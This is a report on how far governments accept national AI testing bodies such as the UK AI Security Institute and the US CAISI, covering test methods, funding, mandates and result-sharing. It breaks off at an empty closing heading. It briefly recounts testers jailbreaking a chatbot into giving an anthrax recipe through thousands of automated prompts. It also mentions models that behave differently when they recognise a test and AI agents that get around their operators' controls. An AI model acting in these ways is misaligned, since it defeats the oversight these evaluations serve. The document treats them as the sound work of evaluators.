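# International acceptance of national AI safety testing bodies

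## What national AI testing bodies do and what accepting them means

A national AI testing body is a government office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent such help. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and now describe their purpose mainly in terms of national security. Several other governments, including those of Japan, France, Singapore and China, have set up similar offices.

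A company in California can release a model to most of the world on the same day. The government of Kenya or Australia, whose officials may never have seen the model before launch, then has to decide whether to trust another country's test of it, test it again, or ignore the matter. Developers have to decide whether to give a foreign government's staff access to an unreleased product.

### How a test runs

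Only the developer has a model before its public release, so a pre-deployment test starts when the developer gives testers access, often to a version with some safeguards switched off. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers learn little about its capabilities in that area. They therefore try to measure what the model can do separately from how hard an attacker must work to get past the safeguards on the version the public will use.

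The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a safeguard test at UK AISI's London offices. Four staff asked a chatbot in various ways what they would need to make anthrax, and it declined to answer. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the model. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

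Capability tests give the model a task to complete. One of UK AISI's is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

Evaluators call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and the value of a test result depends heavily on how well it is done. If the prompts are poor, or the model lacks the tools a real attacker would give it, a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's limits. The main international grouping of testing bodies has tried to establish good practice on this and other points. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the grouping's members agree on. They agree that testers should define a test's purpose before building it and choose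 deliberately between measuring best-case performance and performance in ordinary use. Testers should also check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, report estimates of uncertainty, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

The members did not agree on how much of a testing method to publish. A good technique for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities is also useful to an attacker. Testers therefore have the most reason to withhold the details that anyone abroad would need to check a result.

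After the test, the developer receives the findings, tries to fix the problems and reports back. Some results become public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from general release because it feared the model's hacking ability, and UK AISI published its findings six days later. The New York Times reported that much else goes only to certain government agencies and companies, and that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. UK AISI, however, advertises "privileged access" to developers' approaches. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless that access covers safety work but not training.

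Testing bodies can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber capabilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found them roughly level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. CAISI has also tested DeepSeek's models. Any government with enough computing power and skilled staff could repeat these tests, but it would need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased closed model.

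### Where the institutes came from

UK AISI originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its American counterpart dates from the same month. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

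In November 2024, ten members founded what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network"): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have their own institutes but were not founding members.

The British institute, the US institute and the Network all dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute replaced it with "security" in February, and ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from a British trade body, explains that the institute would focus on the most serious risks rather than on bias and free speech. In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents as "pro-innovation" and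 "pro-science". In December, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

CAISI has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and by mid-October the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses the name CAISI throughout because most of the evidence about the office predates the change.

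The mandate of the American testing office, CAISI, affects how foreigners read its results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's duties. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses American systems and those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works for American dominance of international standards. Because CAISI also promotes American interests, a foreign ministry reading its assessment of a Chinese model has a reason to ask how it made the measurements, even though they may be sound.

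### Unequal members

| Member | Power to demand a model | Staff | Budget | Tests of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | None | More than 100 technical staff | £66m a year | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
| United States (CAISI) | None; works by voluntary agreement | – | $10m to $15m a year | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
| European Union | Yes, under its AI Act | – | – | No access to Mythos as of May 2026 |
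| Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | – | – | – | No access to Mythos as of May 2026 |

A dash marks a point that the Network's announcements don't cover. These gaps matter because a government deciding whose results to trust would want to know how many people produced them.

Of the two leading members, the United States has most of the leading Western developers but a much smaller budget for its testing body. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10m, about one-eighth of the British budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, gives an operating budget of $15m. Even on the higher figure, UK AISI has roughly six times as much money each year, and in October 2026 the British government announced a further £120m for it, according to *Britain pledges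 more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

CAISI has also had a turbulent year. The director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. An executive order of 2 June gave the classified testing of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks officials to let publication continue as far as possible. By November the Associated Press was reporting that publication had stopped. The halt cannot have been complete from the start, since NIST's site carries a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which was not released until 16 June.

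It is less certain who directs the office now. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information, based on an unnamed White House official, that three senior staff would move to the White House. Two former officials, also unnamed, told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence on the findings, while others expect the move to bring the testing office more weight and perhaps more money.

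Despite Britain's advantage in funding, UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. CAISI also works by agreement. In May 2026 it announced agreements on pre-deployment testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on earlier partnerships, which were renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Except where the EU's powers apply, access before release is mostly voluntary.

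It is also a favour that few companies can grant, because the leading developers are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. Britain is a borderline case. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, counts it among the countries with frontier companies and partly attributes its privileged access to that. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes it as home to no major AI developer. They probably differ over whether to count Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but is owned by a Californian company. Kenya and Australia clearly have no leading developer. Most governments can test a closed model after its release, with its safeguards on, rely on someone else's earlier test, or go without testing.

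Relying on another body's test requires that body to share it, and Thurnherr gives reasons why the British and American institutes might not. She proposes checking whether a piece of information contains sensitive company property and whether leaking it would advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. Testing standards, testing software and lessons about running an institute pass both checks easily, and she would share them with the whole Network by default. She would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, and results once a model is public. Because developers who fear leaks may stop cooperating, she would withhold results from before a model's release from the Network, though perhaps not from a trusted ally. Her scheme is a tentative proposal, not a Network rule. Still, if institutes behave roughly as she recommends, most members will learn what a pre-deployment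 test found only after the model is in use.

### Four degrees of acceptance

People mean different things by "accepting" a testing body, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The division below into access, belief, reliance and recognition is this report's own.

*Access* means that a developer gives a testing body a model to test. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's latest frontier model, under the institute's voluntary agreements with developers. The fact that an American company gave a foreign government access is evidence about Google's relations with the British government, but not yet about whether anyone trusts the institute's findings.

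*Belief* means that others think a result is true. According to The New York Times, security experts widely cited UK AISI's findings on Mythos. Citing a result is weaker than believing it, and these experts had little else to cite because no other government body outside the United States had the model. Still, the citations suggest some belief, since people do not usually rely on findings they think are worthless.

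*Reliance* goes further, because others act on a result without repeating the test. The clearest example so far is domestic. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outrun human control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he based the warning on a letter from UK AISI. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI and said that he would seek an agreement among the G20, the group of major economies. The letter gave the institute's overall judgement, which it described as highly uncertain, so he was relying on the institute's expertise more than on any single test. It is also much easier for a government to act on advice from its own institute than from a foreign one.

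*Recognition* means that a law or an agreement gives a test result official standing. For example, a Japanese regulator might be required to accept a British test report in place of one from its own staff. For frontier AI, there are only proposals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for private testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that vouches for laboratories, certify the firms that meet them. This would establish which firms count as competent testers in Britain, but other countries would still have to agree to accept the certificate.

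The four kinds of acceptance need not come in order. Governments can believe a test of an open-weight model even if no developer granted access, and a company can grant access for years to a body whose reports nobody abroad acts on. Copying a testing body is different again. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, after one of UK AISI's leaders visited in 2025, and several institutes use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Both facts suggest respect for British methods, but neither commits anyone to accepting a British result, and a country may adopt Inspect precisely so that it can run its own tests.

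Britain is now inviting the stronger kinds of acceptance. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (1 December 2026), 10 Downing Street says he is opening the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries and offering companies independent evaluation of their models. It is unknown how many countries and companies will take up these offers.

### Three views of what testing is for

Some people see testing as a security function. They hold that the gravest dangers are cyberattacks and weapons, and that testers need access to secrets, intelligence contacts and the confidence of developers to find them. CAISI's mandate comes close to this view. Others see testing as a shared science, in which a result earns trust abroad when outsiders can inspect the method and get the same answer. The Network's new name fits this view. Still others want each country to test for itself, because it could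 lose access that depends on another government's goodwill. Narayan touched on this worry when he announced the British tests, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One open question is whether a security purpose draws allies closer or makes them share less. Governments have long tried to combine security with cooperation among allies through export controls, the licensing rules for sensitive goods and technology, and the brief, heated disputes of 2026 over American models provide more recent evidence. It is also unclear whether a company will give an unreleased model to another country's testers if its own government would prefer it didn't. A third question is whether governments believe results that they cannot repeat, from a tester with an interest in the answer, and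 if they do, what else they would need before accepting a test done in London or Washington in place of their own.

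## The case for building AI testing around national security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, explained the country's turn towards security when he announced UK AISI's new name on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff, who were scientists rather than politicians, would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control. He cited the institute's tests as grounds for urgency. In 2024, models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and attackers could get around the safeguards of every model the institute tested.

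Kyle presented the new name as a clearer label for existing work. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release issued the same day, he said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the institute gained a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

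Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave rather different reasons when he announced CAISI on 3 June 2025. In a statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, he complained that national security had long served as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, but promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". These remarks are consistent if he wanted the standards to be narrow, and he did tell CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Kyle used the word "security" to stress how serious the work was, while Lutnick seems also to have used it to limit what the government would ask of companies.

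That July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Besides assessing adversaries' systems, which was already its duty, CAISI is to keep its tests up to date with help from security agencies and research institutions. One reason the plan gives is that American models are ahead, so adversaries will soon have models that pose the dangers American ones pose now. By this reasoning, the government should test American models even if it fully trusts the companies that make them.

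*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, cites a line in the plan suggesting that regulators should in time explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law. That would be a step towards recognition, though only inside the United States.

### Why keep testers close to security agencies

An AI researcher can get a chatbot to write out a recipe for anthrax but usually can't tell whether the recipe would work. Many of the people who can tell work for defence laboratories and intelligence services. UK AISI therefore works with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess models' dual-use scientific abilities, meaning those with both civilian and harmful uses. It builds on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise to assess hacking abilities. Lutnick's statement lists more partners for CAISI, including the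 Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

Some tests require secret knowledge that these experts have. To find out whether a model could help a government improve a nerve agent, for example, testers have to check the model's answers against correct ones, which a state may have classified because they would help anyone who read them. Testers who use only public knowledge can't easily tell whether a model has gone beyond it. The results of hacking tests may also need to stay secret for a time. If a model finds an unknown flaw in software that banks use, testers can't safely publish the result until someone has fixed the flaw.

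Supporters also expect a security mandate to outlast the government that created it. The US institute began under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it rather than closing it. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie interpreted this as the old core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. This interpretation is plausible because American politicians disagree sharply about whether a government office should check chatbots for bias, but much less about whether it should check if they can help people make bioweapons.

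Testing through CAISI appeals to companies because it is convenient. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's primary point of contact for testing, so that a developer could make one agreement and let the office bring in other agencies. Otherwise, a developer with a powerful new model might have to deal separately with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and several others.

The part of the argument most relevant to foreign acceptance is that secret test results could be shared with allies. Kyle said of the institute's tests of models from around the world, "While we can't discuss these results publicly, we will share them with our allies." Britain and the United States have shared intelligence since the 1940s, in a group that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries already have staff with security clearances, secure networks and long practice in handling each other's secrets,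 so they could share test results through existing channels. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions a memorandum of understanding under which CAISI and UK AISI share research and model testing.

Only four of the Network's ten founding members (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to that intelligence group. The other six would need a separate arrangement to see classified results, and reaching one might take Kenya or Singapore a long time.

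### The American agreements

The United States has the most explicit version of this arrangement. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release. When NIST announced the agreements, it said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, but it didn't list the evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes.

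The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This goes further than what Lutnick described a year earlier, when he said CAISI would lead "unclassified evaluations". CAISI also renegotiated older agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST gave no details of the changes.

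Five leading developers have been willing to deal with a tester that has an openly national-security purpose. This is good evidence that the purpose doesn't deter American companies, but weak evidence about anyone else, because all five belong to American groups and were dealing with their own government.

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that White House officials soon told CAISI to take down the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI and security.

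### The hacking tests of August 2026

President Trump signed that order on 2 June. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), justifies the order on the grounds that advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with very little human help.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. A small group of security officials draws up a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to "trusted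 partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. The order contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

Officials completed the framework around the beginning of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that they had met the order's deadline and that companies remained free to decline the tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had seen a draft and proposed no specific changes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to join White House AI security meeting*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity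 for AI security* says the administration doesn't plan to release the details. Semafor also cites a Politico report, based on unnamed people, that the vetting would cover only the most advanced products of American developers. If that is right, the framework won't produce any results on Chinese models for allies to use.

The new process weakens the claim that companies get one point of contact, because they now deal with both CAISI's agreements and an NSA-led process. The Hindustan Times' sources said some officials were upset because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power, which suggests that at least one large developer valued the original arrangement.

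The claim about continuity is better supported, but only in part. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was still testing frontier models, as it had since the Biden years. But the office lost much of its standing under the new administration, which renamed it. It played only a peripheral role in the government's decision that summer to put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and neither officials nor companies are legally required to listen to it.

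In the autumn, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and the way companies report breaches. The civilian and security offices have also started to publish together. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. CAISI wrote them with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for cyber defence.

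### Can anyone abroad check a secret result?

A government that isn't a trusted ally will at best receive a conclusion without seeing how it was reached. The Federation of American Scientists objects that even inside the United States, no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in research centres that work for the government under contract, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. This would probably make the results more accurate, but a ministry in Nairobi or Paris would still have to trust an American defence contractor instead of an American agency.

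Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy on other grounds. He grants that nobody would trust secret tests of drugs or cars, but argues that the science is too young for anyone to certify an AI model as safe. He sees the framework's real use as giving the US government a head start on developments in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the NSA's tests, but accepting it more or less means conceding the point about foreign acceptance, since a test designed to give one government a head start isn't meant to persuade the others.

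A security mandate doesn't have to keep a testing body from publishing its findings. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos more than a year after it added "security" to its name. CAISI also published assessments under its security mandate until the White House told it to stop in June 2026. The Hindustan Times' sources linked that halt to officials who wanted security to weigh more heavily in testing, and analysts told the newspaper that public sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. On this evidence, how much outsiders see depends less on whether a body tests for weapons and cyberattack risks than on who decides what it may publish.

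Testers can also publish part of a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions are realistic and could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and announced that they typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. Scale withholds the test data so that developers can't train their models on it. Outsiders can therefore read about and dispute the design and the scores, but they can't run the test without help from Scale or CAISI.

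### What a security mandate leaves out

"Safety" covered more than "security" does. According to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, it included misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He also kept in scope the risk that models slip out of human control, which some people wouldn't call a security issue.

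This answers the objection for people in Britain, who can turn to other offices. It is a weaker answer for a foreign government that relies on UK AISI, because the institute's results won't show whether a model treats speakers of that country's languages fairly. The American scope is even narrower. Lutnick's examples were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the August 2026 framework covers only hacking.

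Still, a narrow scope may help acceptance abroad. Governments disagree about which opinions a chatbot should express and what counts as discrimination, so the US government would give little weight to a British judgment on either, and the Chinese government would give it even less. But almost all governments want to keep nerve agents away from terrorists. If any country is going to act on another's test, it is most likely to start with a test for that kind of danger.

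### A tester with a stake in the race

A further difficulty with the American arrangement is its emphasis on international competition. The Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. Lutnick also said the office would work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw the change of name as a move away from public accountability and long-term risk, towards speed and competitiveness. This emphasis strengthens any doubt a foreign ministry may already have about whether CAISI, which assessed DeepSeek's models unfavourably, could have published a favourable assessment.

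Defenders can argue that someone other than the rival has to check the rival's software for backdoors, and that others can repeat the tests when the model is open-weight. The American government also uses CAISI's work to protect itself, so if CAISI exaggerated the weaknesses of Chinese models, other officials would prepare for the wrong attacks. This gives CAISI an incentive to measure accurately, though it applies mainly to what officials tell each other and less to what they choose to publish.

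Much of this objection is specific to CAISI. Britain isn't neutral either, since Kyle called in Munich for the democratic world to maintain its leadership in AI. But he gave the AI Security Institute no duty to track the competition or promote British companies, and the institute describes its mission as equipping "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks. A government could accept the whole argument for testing AI as a security matter and still prefer to get its results from the British institute.

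## The case for testing as a shared science, and who should belong

A chemist in Nairobi can believe a measurement from a London laboratory without trusting the British government, because the laboratory publishes its method and she could repeat the work. People who see AI testing as a shared science argue that governments will likewise accept foreign test results if the testers publish their method, the method favours no country's companies, and testers elsewhere use it too. An official who distrusts American policy towards China could then accept an American result after checking how CAISI produced it.

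The Network is the main attempt to put this into practice. Its ten members have run some tests together, but since the end of 2025 their main public work has been writing down how to run a test properly.

### Dropping "safety" from the Network's name

The United States was the Network's first chair when it began in November 2024. NIST listed four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and global inclusion and information sharing. The members adopted their present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK government announced that they would focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI, with the UK as coordinator.

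One explanation for the new name is that it kept the United States in the Network. CAISI had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier and would have looked odd in a network of AI safety institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) justifies the administration's participation by saying that CAISI wants technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An American official can defend work on measurement in those terms more easily than work on safety. If the United States left, the Network would lose the government with the closest ties to most of the leading Western developers. The British announcement attributes the change to the pace of AI development instead, so this explanation rests on the timing and on NIST's wording.

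Others see a narrower purpose. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the Network's name change for the trade publication MLex as part of a trend. As a measurement network, it need only tell people how well a model has been measured, not whether the model is safe enough to release. The Network's later documents partly support this view, since they deal almost entirely with testing practice. Its members also left the interpretation of results out of their first guidance, although a common approach to interpretation was one of the original aims.

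Both explanations may be right, since the Network may have needed a narrower purpose for the United States to be a member. The narrower purpose seems to be a fairly small problem if governments only want to be able to believe a test result. Two governments can agree that a model scored 60% on a set of hacking tasks while disagreeing about whether that is too dangerous. It is a bigger problem for a government that wants to rely on the result, because its officials have to decide what 60% means for their hospitals and banks, and the Network offers them little help with that.

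### What the members agreed on in February 2026

The AI Security Institute published the members' consensus statement, which covers eight areas. Beyond basic good practice, the members agreed that testers should report each test separately and explain how they drew out the model's abilities in each. Separate reporting helps foreign readers because an overall verdict can hide one alarming result among several reassuring ones. The members also want testers to make the main findings clear to non-specialists and to test in different languages and cultural settings, since a safeguard that works in English may fail elsewhere.

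The statement lists five open questions:

- Should a test start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should testers do first when money, time and staff are short?
- How much of a test should they publish?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including the tools and instructions that a company adds to a model?

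### The first guidance, July 2026

The members turned part of this consensus into detailed advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). They wrote it for third-party evaluators, people who test models that others have made. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers, and it assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests. The main recommendations follow the order of the work:

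- Define the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and explain why the chosen questions measure it.
- Read some of the questions before choosing a benchmark. Check that they aren't so easy that every strong model gets nearly full marks, and consider whether models may have seen the answers in training.
- Grade all models by the same criteria. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can hold another back.
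- Use separate questions for tuning the test and for the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the score.
- Record the settings, including how much reasoning the model may do, which company's servers run it and whether its safeguards are on.
- Run each question several times and compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.
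- Start with small runs, label each version of the test, and keep complete logs.
- Read transcripts for signs of trouble. A model may look up the answers online or behave differently because it recognises a test, and a badly configured server can make it perform worse than it should.

Each of these steps removes a reason why two honest testers might get different scores for the same model. A tester in Tokyo who tunes her prompts on the same questions used for the final score will probably get a higher score than a colleague in Paris who tunes on separate questions. Neither government could tell from the two scores alone what had gone wrong.

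The Network hasn't yet decided whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice, or which steps a poorly funded tester should prioritise. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model has recognised a test if its output doesn't mention it.

The list of excluded tests is a bigger problem for the shared-science view. The guidance doesn't cover attempts to get past safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), or studies of whether a model makes a person better at a dangerous task. It also leaves out assessments that need specialist knowledge and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. UK AISI's anthrax test and its 32-step attack on a corporate network would both fall outside it. So the members have a common method for sets of questions, but not yet for many of the tests that matter most for security. According to UK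 AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will give particular attention to agents next.

The guidance also shows American influence, which could lead a sceptic to doubt that the method is neutral. It repeatedly refers readers to a NIST draft, and NIST said that the February consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. But the guidance draws on British and Singaporean material too. More importantly, anyone can check whether any of its steps favours American models, and none of those listed above obviously does. American influence would matter more in a guide to interpreting results, where governments have to judge how much risk is acceptable.

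### How much should institutes tell each other?

Several members have since published their own answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute addressed how to test whole systems. France's institute advises testers with few resources to first ask which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

Canada's institute recommends as much openness as possible in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. It says testers should disclose any conflict of interest and report a range with each score. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly but could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on a repeat test with similar questions, so a model with 87 correct answers isn't necessarily better. Likewise, if two countries get slightly different scores for the same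 model, neither has necessarily made a mistake.

The institute would withhold three kinds of material: data about weapons or cyberattacks, techniques for getting past safeguards, and many of the test questions. It would withhold questions even on harmless subjects, because a model trained on published questions can score well without having the ability they test. The institute therefore suggests that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, keep some questions hidden and use them to test models.

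This weakens the comparison with the chemist in Nairobi, who can repeat the whole experiment. An outsider can read how a hidden test works but has to trust whoever holds the questions. If members of the Network hold them, it matters a good deal who belongs, because several governments can check the result and everyone else depends on those governments.

Thurnherr is more cautious about what even members should see. She agrees that sharing benefits Britain and the United States. If institutes have similar expectations, companies don't have to satisfy a different set in each country and have less reason to move to the one with the weakest standards. Smaller institutes can also contribute sooner if they don't have to redo existing work. By default, she would share testing standards and software, definitions of AI incidents, and standards for managing risk.

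As with detailed test methods, she would decide case by case whether to share early research results and forecasts of what future models will be able to do. A leaked forecast could show a criminal which model is worth stealing. She would normally withhold reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, access to unreleased models and the models' trained parameters. She thinks these decisions are difficult because safety research and capability research overlap. A leaked test result, for instance, can point a competitor towards a promising line of research.

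Thurnherr and the Canadian institute differ on sharing techniques for breaking safeguards. The Canadian institute lists the Network's members among the trustworthy parties to whom a tester could securely send such techniques, while Thurnherr would decide case by case. The Canadian institute would receive much of this material, so it has an interest in a rule that permits more sharing. But Thurnherr's caution depends partly on the institutes' need for companies' goodwill, and she notes that her scheme would have to change if institutes gained the power to demand information.

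She also mentions a risk of using a common method. If every institute uses the same techniques, they may all miss the same thing. Ten governments that run the same flawed test will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A shared science of testing therefore needs some members to try different methods on the same model.

### Britain and Canada

Two countries that trust each other can share more with each other than the whole Network can. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI partnership. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards and regularly exchange information about new capabilities and test methods. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence group both belong to.

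The standards are meant to help with the "recognition" of good security practices. This does not extend to recognising test results, but compatible standards would make that easier later.

The partnership combines the scientific and security approaches. The Network could have set the partnership's technical aims, but the channels for sensitive material belong to the intelligence group. The partnership therefore provides little evidence of whether countries without intelligence ties would share as much.

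The two governments' only promise on joint testing so far is to explore "coordinated evaluation activities" and staff exchanges. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, which announced the original agreement, had already promised measures to help staff move between the institutes. Britain also offered the Canadian institute a share of its priority access to a public computing facility for joint research. The two institutes have found it easier to fund research together. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* mentions a $1 million partnership on AI alignment (the effort to make models act as people intend), signed in July 2025. If close allies are still exploring coordinated tests after two years, countries that trust each other less will probably need longer.

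### The case for a wider membership

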